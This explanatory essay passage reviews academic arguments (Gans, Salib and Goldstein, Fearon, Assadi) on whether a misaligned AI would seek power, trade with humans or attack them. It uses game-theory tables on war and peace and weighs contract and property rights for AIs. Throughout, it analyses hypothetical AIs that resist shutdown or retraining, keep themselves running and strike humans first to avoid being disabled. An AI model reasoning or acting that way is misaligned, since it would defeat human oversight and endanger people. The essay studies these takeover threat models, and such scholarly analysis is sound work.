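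Gans further assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, when it could have had some, so it never switches the specialist on.

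In Gans's model, a paperclip-making AI would switch on research assistants to look for better ways to make paperclips, because they would have no power of their own and the AI could withhold resources from them. The AI would have to get everything by voluntary trade, so Gans concludes that its existence couldn't make humans worse off.

The paperclip AI could try to get round this by building a specialist that gains power and hands over what it gains. Gans replies that the specialist couldn't be certain it had finished the job or that nobody would need it again. Since being switched off might be permanent, it would have a reason to keep itself running and go on gathering power, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips.

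Although the specialist would be risky, the risk could be worth taking. Suppose the AI could make a million paperclips by working quietly in a factory, or a trillion with the help of a specialist that stayed loyal. If it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it should switch the specialist on whenever the chance of loyalty is above one in a million. Humans should refuse that gamble because they have a great deal to lose, but an AI with few resources and enormous ambitions has much less to lose.

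The AI may also have an easier control problem than humans do, because "make paperclips" is a simpler goal to pass on than human values. A trained AI might not have its goal written down anywhere in a form it could copy, which supports Gans's argument. But it could run faster or on more chips without changing its goal, and that alone might make it much more powerful.

Gans acknowledges that the result depends on an AI having to create a separate agent. The danger would return if a single integrated AI could learn to gain power while keeping its original goal. He makes the same point about AIs that can "just do it" in *AI and the paperclip problem*, a shorter version for general readers, where he considers the greater risk to be a human who deliberately builds an AI to seek power.

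Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, similarly argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because improved AIs would threaten their unimproved originals much as AIs smarter than humans threaten humans. Salib adds that humans might build a dangerous superintelligence without AI help. An AI's reluctance to create a successor would protect people only if its developers were just as reluctant, but they already use their current models to help build the next ones.

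## Whether contract and property rights for AI could make trade the better choice

Under present law, an AI can't own anything, and nobody has to keep a promise made to one. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes war between humans and a misaligned AI more likely. They propose giving capable AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to hold property, and to sue people who harm them or take what they own. They propose these rights to keep humans safe, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer.

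### Why each side would strike first

An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The owner therefore has good reason to shut the first one down or retrain it, and the law would support this. An AI that foresaw this would want to disable humans before they disabled it. Killing only the chief executive who tried to switch it off would be dangerous for the AI, because it would then face everybody else. Threatening it with punishment wouldn't deter it, since it already expects to be switched off.

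Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and an AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down, retraining it and taking total control of it. The table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
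|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by leaving them alone. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. It therefore attacks in either case. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and end up with 2,000 between them instead of the 6,000 they would get if both kept the peace.

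The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order assumes that war is destructive and that each side has something to fear from it. In *44* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Salib agreed that an AI strong enough to win with few losses isn't in a prisoner's dilemma and would prefer war to peace even if humans fought back.

### Why a promise would not be enough

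Humans could promise not to delete an AI or rewrite its goals, while still making it work for them. In the model, this might give an obedient AI 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI would obey because fighting would get it only 1,000, and humans would exploit it because leaving it alone would get them only 3,000. But the peace would depend on humans continuing to exploit the AI, because if they left it alone out of kindness, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

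A small change in the numbers can also make the promise useless. Suppose a one-sided attack brings in 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would obey only if humans gave it more than 1,000, and humans would prefer this to leaving it alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Those shares add up to over 4,000, so 3,999 isn't enough. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

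A contract between humans and an AI not to attack each other wouldn't solve the problem, because no court would be left to hear the case if the AI broke the contract and won.

### Many small contracts

Salib and Goldstein rely instead on ordinary contracts that courts can enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. In their example of a single deal, a buyer gets 3 by paying for the goods and 5 by taking them without paying. If the seller can sue, cheating brings the buyer only 2, so the buyer pays.

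Each trade earns each side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but an attack ends the game. If trade continues, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades. The article concludes that both sides would do best to keep trading.

Humans and AIs could still end up at war, because each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant AIs contract and property rights before they are dangerous. By giving up the chance to exploit a weak AI, humans would show that they meant to trade.

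The figure of 1,667 deals ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just raise the number of deals needed, but this is true only for a very patient player. With a discount factor *d*, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, even trading forever is worth only 3,000, so extra deals can't make up the difference. Meeting the requirement takes less patience if deals are frequent. With one deal a day, the player must value a gain a year from now at about 80 per cent or more of the same gain today.

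A more serious problem is that the model treats the spoils of war as a single payment. The winner would keep using the mines, power stations and computers. If these brought in an extra 5 every round, compared with 3 from trade, patience would make war more attractive, as it does in Thompson's model when the land is worth more without the people.

### What humans would sell

The AI might trade with humans just to get their resources, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would maintain peace only until the AI had them. After that, peace would depend on human work being worth buying.

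Salib and Goldstein think humans may keep an absolute advantage at some jobs for longer than many people expect. Human brains and hands evolved for a messy physical world, and people still fold laundry far better than robots do, to use their example. Data for training AIs on some jobs may be hard to get, and robots may lack the sense of touch that delicate work requires. An AI trained on human writing might also prefer humans to do certain things. But Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually become more efficient than humans at every task the AIs value.

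From then on, the case for trade depends on comparative advantage, and therefore on what the AI is short of. It could copy itself, so it wouldn't be short of time as a person is, but it might be short of chips or energy. Suppose it wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many, so it never runs out of work for its chips. It might give humans something, perhaps a vaccine formula, in return for looking after its servers, and use the chips this frees to find more primes.

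Contract and property rights could make trade the better choice only if what the AI is short of isn't something humans need to live. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI short of energy will take over power production and "let humans starve in the dark", while one short of chips can offer people energy in trade. They add that a more capable AI might move from the dangerous case to the safe one by building fusion reactors.

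The two cases are harder to separate than this suggests, because making and running more chips takes energy and land. Hiring a person also helps the AI only if doing the job itself would tie up scarce chips. If a maintenance robot can do the job with cheap, old chips, hiring a person saves almost nothing the AI values.

The article also suggests that humans could become very rich. As farming and manufacturing became more efficient in the twentieth century, their share of the economy shrank, and the share of sectors that still needed slow human work grew. The same might happen with AI, though that depends on how easily buyers can switch from human services to cheaper goods.

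Salib was more cautious about pay when talking to Filan. He agreed that wages could be too low to live on, and that with a large enough oversupply of workers, wages would fall to almost nothing "and everybody dies". Filan also imagined servers so finely tuned that a person cleaning them could touch only certain parts, with certain kinds of broom. Explaining the job might then be more trouble than doing it. Salib agreed that transaction costs can prevent trade.

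Salib's proposal doesn't need trade to last forever, but both sides must think it might. If they foresaw a date soon when humans would have nothing left to sell, they would expect war then. Each would want to strike before the other, so the war would start now. Filan asked whether people should therefore avoid finding out if such a date is coming. Salib said one option was not to investigate and to hope the AIs didn't either, though on balance he thought it was probably better to know. A superintelligence would presumably work out the answer whether or not people did.

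### Does trade keep states at peace?

Salib and Goldstein compare trade between humans and AIs to trade between countries, which they say makes war less likely. They cite a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

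The link between trade and peace is still disputed, even though a two-to-one majority of studies supports it. Part of the link may also exist because peace makes it easier for countries to trade. The Israeli experiment avoids this problem because the chance to trade was assigned at random, but it measured how people voted, and voters aren't the only ones who decide whether a war starts.

Major trading partners have fought each other, as Britain and Germany did in 1914. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after the Americans cut off its oil. The Japanese attack fits Salib's view that trade restrains people only while they expect it to continue.

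In *48* (Filan, 2026), another episode of AXRP, Guive Assadi blames the wars of the twentieth century on stupid decisions and bad preferences. Filan objects that wanting land isn't inherently crazy. Assadi answers that Germany could have borrowed money and bought land in eastern Europe instead of conquering it. Even if Assadi is right about the leaders, a misaligned AI might have bad preferences too.

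Armstrong pointed out that states also have a reason for peace because much of a country's value lies in its people, whom an invader would have to win over. A superintelligence with enough robots could do without the people, so peace between trading states is weak evidence that a superintelligence would keep the peace with humans.

### When the AI outgrows the bargain

Salib and Goldstein built their model for AIs of "moderate power", meaning roughly human-level systems, with a wide margin either way. They put GPT-4 below this range because people could switch it off instantly. Systems that could defeat humanity with almost no risk are above it, and they write that granting those systems rights makes no difference: "We are dead either way." They think a superintelligence might still fall within the range if it valued human work or had a lot to lose in a war, but one that could win easily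 and replace human workers would be outside it.

An AI might also start within the range and grow out of it, and owning property could help it do so by letting it buy chips, weapons and political influence. If AIs started with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 30 per cent a year while humans' grew by 3 per cent, they would own half of that wealth after about 20 years and 99 per cent after about 40.

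Humans would by then be about three times as rich as at the start, so losing their share of ownership needn't make them poor. But courts need police and officials to enforce their rulings, and taxes to fund that enforcement. If AIs owned and ran nearly everything, a court could hardly make them pay damages. The buyer in the small contract would then again choose between 3 for paying and 5 for cheating, with only the loss of future trade to discourage cheating.

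The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar problem between states in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), which asks why rational governments fight when war is costly and risky. Under very broad conditions, there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. For example, suppose a war would destroy 20 of every 100 units of income, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40.

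One of Fearon's explanations is a commitment problem, in which the two sides can see a good settlement but one can't be trusted to keep it later. Suppose the same 100 units are a yearly income for 20 years, and the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 95 per cent after the first year.

| What humans can expect | Units over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Fight now: 40 a year | 800 |
| Wait: at most 100 in the first year, then 24 a year | 556 |
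| A settlement that the AI keeps: 45 a year | 900 |

If humans wait, the AI can expect 76 a year from a later war, because it would have a 95 per cent chance of winning the 80 units that survived. It won't settle for less, which leaves at most 24 a year for humans. Even if the AI gave them everything in the first year, humans would do better by fighting at once.

The settlement in the last row would give the AI 1,100 units, so both sides prefer it to an early war. But from the second year the AI could get more by breaking it, and humans know this. The growth in the AI's power wouldn't cause a war if something could make the AI keep the agreement. A small growth in power might not cause a war even without enforcement. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 55 per cent, it could expect 44 a year from a later war, so humans could keep as much as 56.

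Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger and use it to argue against bare promises. They think trade avoids it by creating new wealth, but trade has to create enough. In the settlement above, the AI gets 55 a year and could expect 76 from war. For it to keep its word, trade with living humans would have to be worth more than 21 to it every year.

Their main reply is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight, and could require it to record how it uses its computing power. It could also deny AIs the right to privacy or the right to copy themselves. An AI that owned property would have something to lose, so courts could punish it with small or large fines, whereas now the main punishment available is to switch it off or retrain it. Salib suggested to Filan that the first AI given rights might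 receive them only if it accepted rules that slowed AI progress.

This is a sensible response to Fearon's problem, because if the AI never becomes much stronger, humans don't have to trust a stronger AI later. But the rules would have to bind every AI and every developer, including companies and countries competing to build stronger systems. An AI that secretly broke the rules might also become too strong to punish before anyone noticed.

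Salib and Goldstein also suggest making humans more dangerous to attack. An off switch that worked only some of the time would still give an AI something to fear. Another system could cripple advanced chip production if humans were losing a war, and the loss of chips would hurt an AI more than it would hurt people. These threats could deter a moderately powerful AI, but a stronger one would have good reason to disable the systems, or stockpile chips, before it attacked.

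The article argues that rights would probably reduce the danger overall, since its model predicts almost certain war without them. It argues that rights would at worst delay the war, though a later war could be deadlier. If humans had an even chance of surviving an early war and no chance of surviving a late one, granting rights would improve their chances only if lasting peace were more than 50 per cent likely. If there were also a 30 per cent chance of avoiding war without granting rights, that threshold would rise to 65 per cent.

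### Fear of being next

Assadi's case for AI property rights doesn't require humans to be useful. He argues that people could live on rent and dividends while AIs did all the work, and that the AIs would leave human property alone because seizing it would make other owners afraid of losing theirs. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs.

He points out that the other 49 American states could change the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, worth roughly a trillion dollars. He says they don't because everyone else would wonder who was next. Similarly, an AI that expected newer models to make it obsolete wouldn't want a rule that useless owners lose their property.

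Filan doubted that AIs would see themselves as in the same position as humans, since it may be much easier to upgrade an AI than a person. Assadi replied that humans might be upgraded too. Filan also worried that property rights would be hard to restore once an AI had broken them, and supposed that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of taking human property. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent. Assadi thought the others might stop it to protect the system they all relied on.

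Assadi's historical examples give less support to the idea that useless owners would be safe. He says the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax the population instead. In that story, the Chinese survived because they produced something to tax. In Tasmania, where the technological gap was enormous, British settlement almost wiped out the indigenous population. Assadi argues that the Tasmanians had never shared a property system with the settlers, whereas humans and AIs could share one long before the gap became so large.

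Contract and property rights might protect people in a world of many AIs that relied on the same banks, courts and markets, because an AI that seized human property might fear that its own would be taken next. These rights would offer much less protection against a single superintelligence, or a group of AIs that agreed to exclude humans from them, because neither would have reason to fear the same treatment.
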